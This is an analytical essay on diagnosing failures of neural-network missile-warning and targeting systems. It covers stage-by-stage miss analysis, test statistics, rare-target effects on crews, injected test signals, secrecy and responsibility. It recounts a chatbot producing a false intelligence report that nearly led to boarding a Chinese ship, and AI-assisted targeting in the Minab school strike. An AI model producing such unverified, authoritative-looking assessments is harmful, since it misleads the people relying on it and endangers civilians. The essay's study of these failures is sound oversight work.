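Even when a miss is known, its cause can be hard to determine. In October 2026 Russia hit Kyiv with five ballistic missiles. The Ukrainian news report *Чому балістика може долетіти до Києва без попередження* (24 Канал, 2026) said that the United States had reported not detecting the launches. A second report, *Тишина перед ударом* (24 Канал, 2026), gave bad weather as the official reason for the missing warning, but an aviation expert suspected political motives. The official reason is plausible, because thick cloud can hide a missile's plume from an infrared satellite until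 the missile climbs above it. But people in Kyiv would have seen no difference between a hidden plume, a track that software had discarded and a warning that an ally had withheld.

Drones have also arrived without warning, for different reasons. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait*, a forthcoming US Army report will probably conclude that a drone that killed six people at a base in Kuwait evaded every detection system there. Ynet reported that Israel's military detected the drone that exploded at Ramon Airport but had not classified it as hostile, so it raised no alert. Israeli forces spent about six minutes following a drone that killed a man in Tel Aviv in 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF yet to explain why extended-range drone wasn't engaged*. Janes quoted an air force official who blamed a person for the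 wrong classification and said the force did not rely on an automatic system for that task.

### Finding where the object disappeared

Investigators first have to establish that a missile flew, and when and where, without relying on the warning system's output. They can use a radar track, data from another satellite, an announcement by the launching country, or wreckage. From the missile's path, engineers can calculate which pixels its plume should have crossed, then look for the plume in the stored data from each processing stage.

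| Stage | Sign that the object was still present | Likely explanation if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | A bright spot moves along the calculated path | Cloud hid the plume, or it was too faint |
| Background subtraction | The spot still stands out | The software treated the plume as background |
| Candidate detections | The list includes the spot's position | The spot fell below the detection limit |
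| Tracking | The software joined the detections into a track | It left them separate or joined them to another object |
| Classification | The track's score reached the threshold | The network scored it as harmless |
| Display | The track appears in the screen recording | The software hid it or merged it with another track |

If the track was on the screen, the remaining question is why the crew did not report it. Otherwise, investigators concentrate on the first stage where the object is missing.

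*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated search of this kind, applied to software that finds objects in photographs. The software proposes regions that may contain an object, adjusts their outlines, classifies them and removes duplicates. For each missed object, the method looks for an adjusted outline that fits it well. If one exists and has a high enough score for the right class, the software must have discarded it as a duplicate. If the score is too low, the classifier is responsible. If no adjusted outline fits, the method checks the original proposals to see whether the software spoiled a good outline while adjusting it or never proposed one.

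On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the two detectors tested missed 29 and 33 per cent of the objects. The classifier caused 77.5 per cent of one detector's misses and 94 per cent of the other's. The final output was often misleading about which stage had failed. When a detector drew a badly placed outline near an object, the cause was usually the classifier rather than the stage that places outlines, because the classifier could score a badly placed outline higher than a good one.

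These shares would not apply to infrared data. Even among photographs, the main cause changed with the conditions. For robots exploring underground, the classifier mostly mistook objects for background, but for objects held at unusual angles, it mostly confused one object with another. The same search would still work on infrared data, provided the system stores each stage's output, including the tracks it rejects.

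### Comparing scores

If the classifier rejected the track, investigators compare the track's score with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, a missile that scored 0.84 was only narrowly rejected. A score of 0.02 is harder to interpret, because the network may not have responded to the missile at all, or its response may have counted as evidence of something harmless.

*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) separated these possibilities in a network that searches radio-telescope data for signs of alien transmitters. Imran added 15,000 artificial signals to real recordings, without retraining the network, and compared each recording's score before and after. Bright, steeply slanting lines raised the score in 94 per cent of cases, but usually by too little to reach the threshold. Pulsed signals left the typical score almost unchanged. However,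 a heatmap followed the path of the pulses, and in 10 of 12 examples, erasing the highlighted regions raised the score more than erasing random ones. The network had apparently responded to the pulses, but parts of them had lowered the score.

The remedy depends on why the network missed the object. If the network did not respond to the object, the obvious step is to add more examples of it to the training data. If the network treated the object as harmless, engineers should also look for similar-looking harmless examples in the training data that may have caused this.

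Imran also found that the network could miss brighter signals more easily. It detected 59 per cent of a familiar type of line when the line was half as strong as the typical noise, but only 9 per cent when it was four times as strong. Perhaps the network had learned to treat brightness as a sign of interference, or perhaps the way the lines were added made bright ones unrealistic. Imran tested neither explanation. Investigators of a missed missile should not assume that a network that can detect a faint plume will also detect a bright one.

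Gradient-based heatmaps are weak evidence here. *PhaseWin* (2026) found that searching many combinations of image regions was substantially more informative, even for objects the detector had missed entirely.

### The nearest object that the network detected

The next step is to find a similar object that the network did detect, and work out which difference between the two mattered. In Imran's results, the network detected the familiar line 59 per cent of the time. That line drifted sideways by three channels in a picture 256 channels wide. A line of the same strength with no drift raised hardly more alarms than an empty recording. The slight tilt made the difference, but it is unclear whether the network required a tilt or had learned to reject vertical lines as interference.

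Suppose a missed missile scored 0.31, and a missile of the same type, recorded by the same satellite, scored 0.91. The two recordings differ in their background and in how quickly the plume brightened. Replacing the missed missile's background with the one from the other recording raises its score only to 0.34, but replacing its brightness curve raises the score to 0.88. The investigators can then change the curve gradually to find where the score crosses 0.85, predict which other launches the network would miss, and test the prediction on the archive.

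People may misjudge which signals the network processes similarly. Imran expected the network to do worse as signals became less like a straight line, but it did best on S-shaped signals, detecting 90 per cent of the brightest ones. Investigators should therefore also look for comparison launches that produced similar activations in the network.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot battery that failed to engage a Scud at Dhahran on 25 February 1991 had a much simpler fault, and GAO could describe it exactly. After detecting a possible Scud, the radar predicted where it would appear next and examined only a small area, called the range gate, around that point. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one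 third can't be written exactly in decimal, so the conversion lost a tiny fraction of a second with every tenth.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials in the Army's Patriot office said the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

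GAO's staff confirmed the explanation by examining the program, including selected machine instructions, and repeating the key calculations. They did not need a recording from the battery, because the same arithmetic applied to every Patriot running that software. The Army could have worked out the 20-hour limit before the attack, since Israeli data had shown a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Instead, it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

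No comparable calculation would give a general limit for a neural network. In the missed-missile example, the investigators can find the brightness curve at which the score crosses the threshold, but a different cloud or viewing angle could move that point. To estimate how often the network misses missiles, they have to test it on examples.

### What a test without misses can prove

The Space Force's false-track software discarded no real missiles in the test, but Sodders did not say how many the test included. If the test's 100,000 tracks had the same mix as daily operations, with one real track for every 1,200 false ones, about 83 were real.

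If the software misses a share *p* of real missiles, the chance that it misses none of 83 is (1 − *p*)⁸³. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.5 per cent, so a test with no misses would rule out higher miss rates with 95 per cent confidence. At the published volume of about 65 real events a year, a 3.5 per cent miss rate would mean missing about two a year.

This is only an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. Developers often include extra examples of the rarer class, so the test may have had more real tracks, which would make the bound much lower.

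| Real tracks in the test, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible | Real events missed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% | About 2 a year |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in about 5 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in about 50 years |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 1 in about 250 years |

The calculation also depends on the real tracks being independent and typical of future ones. If most came from a few types of short-range missile in one war, 10,000 tracks would provide little evidence about a new submarine-launched missile. The result would also be weaker evidence if the team had used the same tracks to choose the threshold, because the team could have lowered it until no real track was lost.

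The labels are a more serious problem. If the right answers for the test came from the crews' own logs, any missile the crews had overlooked would count as a false track. The software could have discarded it and received credit for removing a false alarm. The test would then show only that the software kept the missiles people had already recognised.

### Why people overlook rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with searches of cluttered pictures, and many later experiments confirmed it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent.

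Caruso and colleagues combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists were no less affected than novices. The largest effects tended to come from small studies, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

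Few of these experiments used targets as rare as real missiles. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from a game in which players searched luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

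The Space Force's filter would raise the share of real tracks from about 0.08 to 0.4 per cent, so the crew might overlook fewer of the missiles that remain on the screen. Whether the filter helps overall depends on how many missiles it removes. If the crew recognises a share *d*₀ of missiles without the filter and *d*₁ of those it sees with the filter, and the filter discards a share *m*, the filter reduces the total number of misses only if

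(1 − *m*) × *d*₁ > *d*₀

If the filter raises the crew's detection rate from 27 to 60 per cent, it can discard more than half of all missiles before it does more harm than good. If a well-trained crew improves only from 95 to 97 per cent, the limit is about 2 per cent, and a test with 83 real tracks could not rule out a higher discard rate.

Labelling doubtful tracks instead of hiding them may offer less protection than it seems to. If the software labelled 80 per cent of false tracks and 3.5 per cent of real ones as false, only about one in 27,000 of the labelled tracks would be a missile, so a crew would have little reason to examine them closely.

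The laboratory results may not transfer directly, because participants had to find an object hidden among others, while a warning crew judges tracks that software has already picked out. Caruso and colleagues note that in some experiments on classifying single objects, people who received no feedback did the opposite and began putting more things in the rare class. With feedback after every answer, people became more reluctant to report it. Immediate feedback might therefore help crews learn when to overrule the software, but it could also make them slower to report a missile.

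*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of warning crews, shorter shifts might help more than further training in recognising plumes.

### Injected test targets

Engineers can find silent failures by inserting artificial missiles into real data and counting how many the system reports. Because they know where each one should appear, they can also identify the stage that loses it. If the software reported all 3,000 inserted missiles, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 0.1 per cent, but only for missiles like the inserted ones.

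Airports use a similar method on human screeners. Their X-ray software projects pictures of weapons into passengers' bags and afterwards identifies the threat as artificial. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inserted targets also improve detection. Its 160 participants searched for a rare T or a rare O among other letters. When all the inserted targets were the same letter, people found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that people had begun to look first at shapes resembling the commonly inserted target. A warning crew that practised mainly on one type of missile might therefore become no better at noticing another.

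Inserted targets could also make people too ready to report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but the letters in their experiment were so easy to tell apart that false alarms were very rare throughout.

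Physicists have used secret test signals to check an entire system, including its staff. In September 2010 the LIGO and Virgo observatories, which look for gravitational waves, recorded what looked like two collapsed stars merging. Scientists spent months analysing the signal and approved a paper announcing the discovery before colleagues revealed that they had inserted it. The staff had passed the test, but the software that created the signal contained two errors, one of which made the signal appear to come from the wrong part of the sky. A simulated missile signal could contain similar errors, and engineers might then blame the network for missing a signal that no real missile would produce.

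Five years later, LIGO recorded its first gravitational wave. Evans's *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* reports that many, if not all, of the scientists who knew about the signal at first assumed it was a test, because test signals were common and nobody had observed a real gravitational wave. Evans ruled out an inserted test signal by checking that 30 recorded signals from different points in the control system agreed with the light detectors' readings.

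A warning crew would have reason to assume that a real attack was a test, since every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and the crew would have only about three minutes to check. Mistaking a test for an attack is just as dangerous. In 1979, fighters took off after exercise data reached NORAD's live display, and regularly inserting test data would create many more chances for such a leak.

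A permanent marker on each inserted signal would reduce the risk of confusing it with real data. *LIGO Virgo firedrills* describes a system in which the data always contain a record of the insertion and analysts promise not to look at it. In a warning centre, though, the duty commander would need to see the marker at once. A fault that attached the marker to real data could also make the crew dismiss a missile as a test.

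Engineers can avoid most of these dangers by inserting the missiles into a separate copy of the software that receives live sensor data but has no connection to the crew's displays or the command network. This would show what the trackers and the network miss with the current weather and satellites. It would not show what the crew misses, and secretly inserting missiles into the live display to find out is too dangerous. Crews can instead take the same test in a training room, where they will know it is a test and probably pay closer attention than on an ordinary night shift.

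## Investigating under military secrecy

Investigators need the raw frames, the exact model and the cooperation of the people on duty to replay an event, swap its background or test an explanation. Air crash investigators can usually demand the equivalent, but after a false nuclear warning, the armed force that holds the evidence can refuse to share it, sometimes for good reasons.

### How a warning incident differs from an air crash

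When an airliner crashes, an agency that neither flies nor builds aircraft leads the investigation, and international civil aviation rules make preventing accidents its only purpose. Investigating a false nuclear warning differs in five ways, and each obstructs part of the diagnosis.

| Difference from an air crash | Step it obstructs | What investigators can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No independent investigator by default | Testing explanations that would embarrass the command | Have a second team repeat the tests |
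| Classified sensor data | Establishing what was physically there | Check public weather images and the sun's position |
| A model that belongs to a contractor | Replaying the event and searching the training data | Specify tests for the contractor's engineers to run |
| Very few comparable events | Telling a pattern from a single accident | Study the many minor errors |
| Pressure to restore the system at once | Preserving the faulty version and its memory | Copy both before anyone restarts the software |

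The command that runs the system would normally investigate it. That command set the alarm threshold, accepted the software and trained the crew, so it would be examining its own decisions. Even an honest inquiry can go wrong by stopping at a real but convenient cause, such as an officer's mistake. An alarm that stays secret is unlikely to attract an outside inquiry. US senators and congressional auditors examined NORAD's failures in 1980 and 1981 after newspapers had reported the false alarms.

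Secrecy also divides the evidence among people who aren't allowed to share it with each other. An engineer cleared to see infrared frames may not be cleared to read intelligence reports based on intercepted messages. This doesn't matter if the model scores only infrared data, but the engineer can't reproduce the score of a model that also uses the reports. If the engineer substitutes zeros or an invented report, the model will score a different event.

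The contractor's rights can obstruct an investigation just as much. A government that pays to use a model doesn't necessarily acquire the right to copy its parameters, inspect its training data or retrain it. The contractor may also have built its product on another company's model, which it can't inspect either. The contractor's engineers know the software best, but they have an interest in finding the fault elsewhere.

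Because serious false alarms are rare, any conclusion about what caused one is weaker. Suppose they have occurred about once every ten years, and one occurs within a year of a software upgrade. The upgrade is an obvious possible cause, but the chance of at least one such alarm in any given year is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent, so the timing could easily be a coincidence. A second alarm in the same year would be much stronger evidence that the upgrade was responsible, because chance alone would produce two or more in only about one year in 200. Air-crash investigators can draw on thousands of uneventful flights by the same type of aircraft, and on the confidential reports of near misses that NASA has collected since 1976. A warning command could collect reports of near misses too, since its software and crews presumably correct small errors every day.

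A government can't switch off its only missile-warning satellites for a week while investigators work, whereas American regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. Engineers will want to restart the software or return to an older version within minutes, and a restart erases whatever the network has carried over from earlier frames. Copying that memory first takes little time, but the restart procedure has to include it because nobody is likely to think of it during an alarm.

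### Convincing a rival

Suppose a government puts its bombers on alert because a network has misclassified sunlit clouds as missiles. A rival can see the bombers but not the alarm, and may conclude that an attack is coming. The government then has to persuade the rival that it reacted to a software error.

An assurance alone does little to persuade a rival, because a lying government would give the same one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would blame its software in 95 per cent of real accidents and in 80 per cent of cases where it had meant to threaten. A rival that first put the probability of an accident at 50 per cent would raise it only to 54 per cent after hearing the explanation. To persuade the rival, the government needs evidence that would be hard to produce if the story were false.

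A state whose system mistook reflected sunlight for a missile can safely give a rival some evidence of the error. The rival has its own weather images and can calculate where the sun was, so it can confirm that a reflection was possible. It can't confirm that the reflection reached the sensor and that the network scored it as a missile. The raw frames would help to show this, but they would also reveal how faint a plume the satellite can detect. Giving away the model would be even more damaging, because the rival's engineers could search for a plume that it scores as harmless, or a harmless scene that sets off another alarm. Even a frank explanation in words would reveal the conditions under which the system makes mistakes.

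After NORAD's false alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a message about the danger of such errors. The Americans rejected the complaint. At that point NORAD's investigators had only begun their tests, so Carter could not have given Brezhnev a proven cause even if secrecy had been no obstacle.

A more recent accident between two nuclear-armed states left much better physical evidence. On 9 March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers and attributed the launch to departures from standard procedure. Pakistan rejected this account and repeated its request. The two countries still avoided a crisis, so a state can hold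 back without accepting every detail of its rival's explanation. But Pakistan could inspect the wreckage of a single unarmed missile, whereas a false warning gives the other side no physical evidence to examine.

Cryptography could let a rival check some of a government's claims about an event without seeing all the secret data. Soon after the event, the government could send its rival a hash of the recording, a short number computed from the data so that nobody can feasibly find a different recording with the same number. If the government later showed some of the frames, the rival could check that they had not changed since the hash was sent. A zero-knowledge proof, which is more elaborate, could show that a particular model gave a particular input a score of 0.93 without revealing the model or the input.

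Such a proof covers only the arithmetic. The government could have invented the input, or run a model that was never in the warning centre. If the government gave the rival a hash of the model in advance, it would be harder to substitute another model, but the hash would not prove that the satellite had produced the input. Proving that would probably require trusted hardware on the sensor, and the rival would want to inspect the hardware.

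The United States and Russia have tried sharing sensor data. Over the new year of 2000, when many people feared that the date change would cause computer failures, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado and monitored shared warning information. The two governments agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a centre would be most useful during an alarm, because Russian officers could immediately say that they had launched nothing. It would be less useful for explaining why a neural network had reacted.

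### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air.

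The full article, which nuclear-news republished, traces the error to an analyst working in special operations. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials discovered the mistake only shortly before the planned operation, when they looked more closely.

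The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because a chatbot's answer might have made an officer cautious, but a standard report looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked the sources. The chatbot also combined public and secret material, which made it harder to tell which evidence supported each claim. A threat-fusion system that used such a report as an input would pass the error on to a warning crew, who would have far less time to catch it than the officials did in this case.

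Lillis and Cohen could not find out what the cargo really was, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to their questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relayed CNN's account without independently confirming it. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what China would have done, and a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic protest.

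The available accounts also don't explain why the chatbot made the error. To find out, investigators would need the analyst's exact questions, the documents the chatbot retrieved, and the model version. They could then rerun the questions without the public documents, and again without the intercepted signals, to see whether the wrong identification disappeared. If the manifest was ambiguous, a human analyst might have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

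Even the short published summaries assign blame differently. The Straits Times attributed the misidentification to the analyst, while Lillis and Cohen attributed it to the chatbot. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) stresses that the model was under direct human supervision throughout. All three descriptions fit the reported facts, because the chatbot produced the claim and the analyst adopted it.

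### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Iran's ambassador to Germany put the number at 168 in *Minab schoolchildren victims of 'two dirty bombs'* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet PressTV. PressTV added that Washington had not formally accepted responsibility. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters.

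The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. It began the inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relayed a CNN report that a separate review of the intelligence had fallen behind. In July members of Congress called for the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect no publication before the elections of 3 November, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November O'Connor wrote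 that the Pentagon had still released nothing.

Military secrecy does not fully explain the delay. The Pentagon published a redacted version of its *Vincennes* inquiry within seven weeks of the shootdown. A nearly complete inquiry could be published the same way.

Most of what outsiders know about why the United States struck a school in Iran comes from anonymous officials. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), an article in Russian state media, relays Bloomberg's account of a record-keeping failure. Years before the war, an American analyst noticed changes at the site, which the United States had listed as a military facility, and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose targets, so commanders never learned that the site had become a school.

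The military also used the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps select targets. According to O'Connor, it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. Retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving an opinion, not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

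The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A company that doesn't know whether the military used its model in a particular strike can't explain what the model produced.

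The competing explanations could be true together. If Maven drew on a database that still listed the site as military, it would be expected to recommend the site because its input was wrong. The reviewers could then have approved the recommendation because they had the same database and little time. Investigators with access to the records could measure how much each factor contributed.

| Proposed cause | Test | Result that would support it |
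|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | Run the target selection again with the analyst's note in the database | The site drops off the list |
| Maven's processing | Give experienced analysts the same records without Maven's recommendation | They reject the site |
| Hurried or uncritical review | Examine logs of what the reviewers opened and for how long | They approved the site without looking at recent images |

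Former officials who spoke to O'Connor thought that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. If they are right, the software and the people who adopted it could still be at fault, because a system that produces targets faster than anyone can check them has a design problem even if each component works. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers had very little time and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence. Agahi cites Minab in warning nuclear planners against relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

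According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has already tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. The checking software could catch an outdated record if it receives newer images or the notes that the database lacked, but it will confirm the error if it reads only the same database. Outsiders can't tell which will happen because they don't know what cause the inquiry found or what data the new software uses.

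### Dividing responsibility

If nobody can say why a model reacted as it did, it may seem that nobody is responsible for the result, a problem the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could control or foresee, and that the makers of a learning machine can't fully foresee what it will do. The usual reply is that people knew the machine was unpredictable and still decided where to use it, so they can be held responsible for that decision.

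The reply is more persuasive for a warning system. An inquiry can settle most of what it needs to know about each person's conduct without finding out why the model did or did not react.

| Party | A question that investigators can answer without the model's reason |
|---|---|
| Operator | Did the screen show evidence against the warning, and was there time to examine it? |
| Commander | Did the command use the software in conditions that the tests had not covered? |
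| Developer | Did the company know of similar errors and keep them from the customer? |
| Tester | Did the tests include scenes like this one, and did anyone report the gaps? |

Operators are the easiest people to blame because they act last. Arizona prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber after the crash in Tempe, although Uber's software had failed to predict the pedestrian's path. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they barely control. Operators should arguably keep some responsibility, since a crew that could never be at fault would have less reason to question the software. But it is unfair to punish an officer for accepting a score of 0.99 in three minutes if the command had trained the crew to trust the score and provided no second source to check it against.

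Commanders decide whether to rely on the software and how many people will check it. They can object that they are not engineers and that specialists certified the system. That defence is reasonable if the certificate covered the way they used the software, but not if they lowered the threshold, reduced the crew or used it to monitor a new region without asking for further tests.

The developer usually knows most about the model and could have found the fault most easily. But the government may have supplied the training data, set the performance target and insisted on a delivery date. American law gives contractors considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers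 it knew of. This test suits a helicopter part better than a neural network, because nobody can specify every scene in which a network should not react. A contractor could meet an agreed error rate and still deliver a model that reacts to cloud edges. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims over the *Vincennes* shootdown against both the government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system.

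Testers can prevent an accident only if they get enough time and data. It would be unreasonable to blame them for every failure they didn't predict, but they should answer for what they reported. If a tester warned that the software had encountered only 83 real missiles and a commander ignored the warning, the tester did the job properly and the commander is at fault. If the tester instead described the software as never missing a missile, the tester bears more of the responsibility.

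Having a human make the final decision therefore settles less than Petraeus's remark may suggest. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be when decision-makers depend on AI-generated assessments or lack the time to work without them. The internal division of blame hardly matters to a rival state. International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or contractor was at fault.

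Trying to assign blame can also make the cause harder to find. An officer who expects a court martial has good reason to say little. The US armed services therefore often hold two separate inquiries after an aircraft accident: a safety inquiry that can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a legal one whose findings can support punishment. A warning command could do the same. The safety inquiry would still need to pass the recordings to the legal one, or the command could hide them by giving them to the safety investigators first.

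### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. It defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The former US ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led an American fail-safe review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

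According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines assumptions behind the older reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can adequately validate them. It adds that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of specialist working on the same tests. Otherwise the AI specialists might declare a model accurate without realising that a single error could reach the president, and the nuclear specialists might approve a procedure that relies on a meaningless confidence score.

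Reviews are well suited to finding problems that an investigator can't fix after the event. A review team could stage a false alarm and check whether engineers can replay it the next day. It could also check whether the rejected tracks are still in storage, whether the contract gives the government access to the model, and whether anyone has clearance to see all the inputs. These checks would cost little, and the team would not need to understand the network.

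The weakness is that a government commissions the review, chooses its members and decides what to publish, and secret recommendations are easy to ignore. A periodic review can also quickly go out of date if the contractor retrains the model every few months. New versions should therefore get a smaller review, particularly when they change what the crew sees.

### Investigators with clearance

A standing team of investigators would deal more directly with an individual alarm. Its members would already hold the necessary clearances, because arranging them after an event could take months. They would report to someone outside the warning command. The software contract would guarantee them a working copy of the model, its training data and the tools to run it.

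In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose staff can examine classified work, to oversee safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The board can't order changes, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must answer, which makes inaction harder to hide. A board for warning systems could work in much the same way, with details of sensor performance kept in secret annexes.

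Investigators could work in a secure room at the contractor's site, so the contractor need not hand over the model permanently. They would have to choose the tests themselves and be able to confirm that the copy they test matches the model that raised the alarm. They should also be able to run the model as often as they like, alter its inputs and inspect its internal activations. A limited number of queries might be enough to reproduce an alarm but not to tell whether a shortcut or distribution shift caused it.

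Suitable investigators would be hard to find, because anyone who understands infrared sensors, neural networks and nuclear procedures has probably worked for the command or one of its contractors. Mixed teams, declared interests and a second group to repeat the most important tests would reduce this problem. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. With a permanent team, that check would be a duty rather than left to the command's discretion.

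Even an excellent national team might not convince a rival government, which would have to trust another government's employees. The team could still help its own government avoid giving explanations that later change, as India's did in 2022.

### An agreement on incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement between states on incidents with autonomous systems. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The 1972 agreement prohibited, among other things, simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and it gave the two navies a way to discuss incidents directly and at regular meetings.

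An equivalent for autonomous systems could set rules for how drones and uncrewed ships behave near another country's forces, and provide a channel for reporting malfunctions. Its main attraction is speed. If an uncrewed vessel strays towards a rival's submarine, a call between officers who already know each other could prevent retaliation before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

The naval model fits a false warning less well. Both crews see and record a near-collision between ships, but only one side has the evidence when a network mistakes cloud for missiles. An agreement could help the two governments discuss the visible reaction, such as bombers taking off, but could not establish its cause unless they also agreed on what data to exchange. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate provocation as a software error.

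An agreement that covered only "autonomous" actions, those a machine takes by itself, would also leave out important cases. It would not cover the Chinese ship, which officers had prepared to board because of a written report, or the strike on Minab, which a human probably approved. Nor would it cover a nuclear alert ordered by a president who had believed a false score.

In an older and more relevant agreement, signed in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Governments could extend that duty to alarms they suspect their own software caused. They could notify each other before knowing why the network had reacted, and could give the time and affected region without releasing any images. But a government in the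 middle of an alarm may not yet suspect its software, and may be reluctant to tell a possible attacker that its warning system is unreliable.

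## Correcting the system and deciding whether to rely on it again

Whether an investigation ends with a proven cause, a probable one or none, the command has to decide what to do with the software. The command has six main options and can combine them.

| Option | What it can fix | What it may break | Where the damage would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Errors with scores close to it | Detection of missiles with middling scores, or the false-alarm rate | Past tracks that scored between the old and new settings |
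| Retrain the network | A wrongly learned pattern, if the new data cover it | Any detection the old version got right | Past launches that only the old version detects |
| Add a written rule | One well-understood harmless cause | Detection of a missile that happens to fit the rule | Artificial plumes inserted into scenes that the rule covers |
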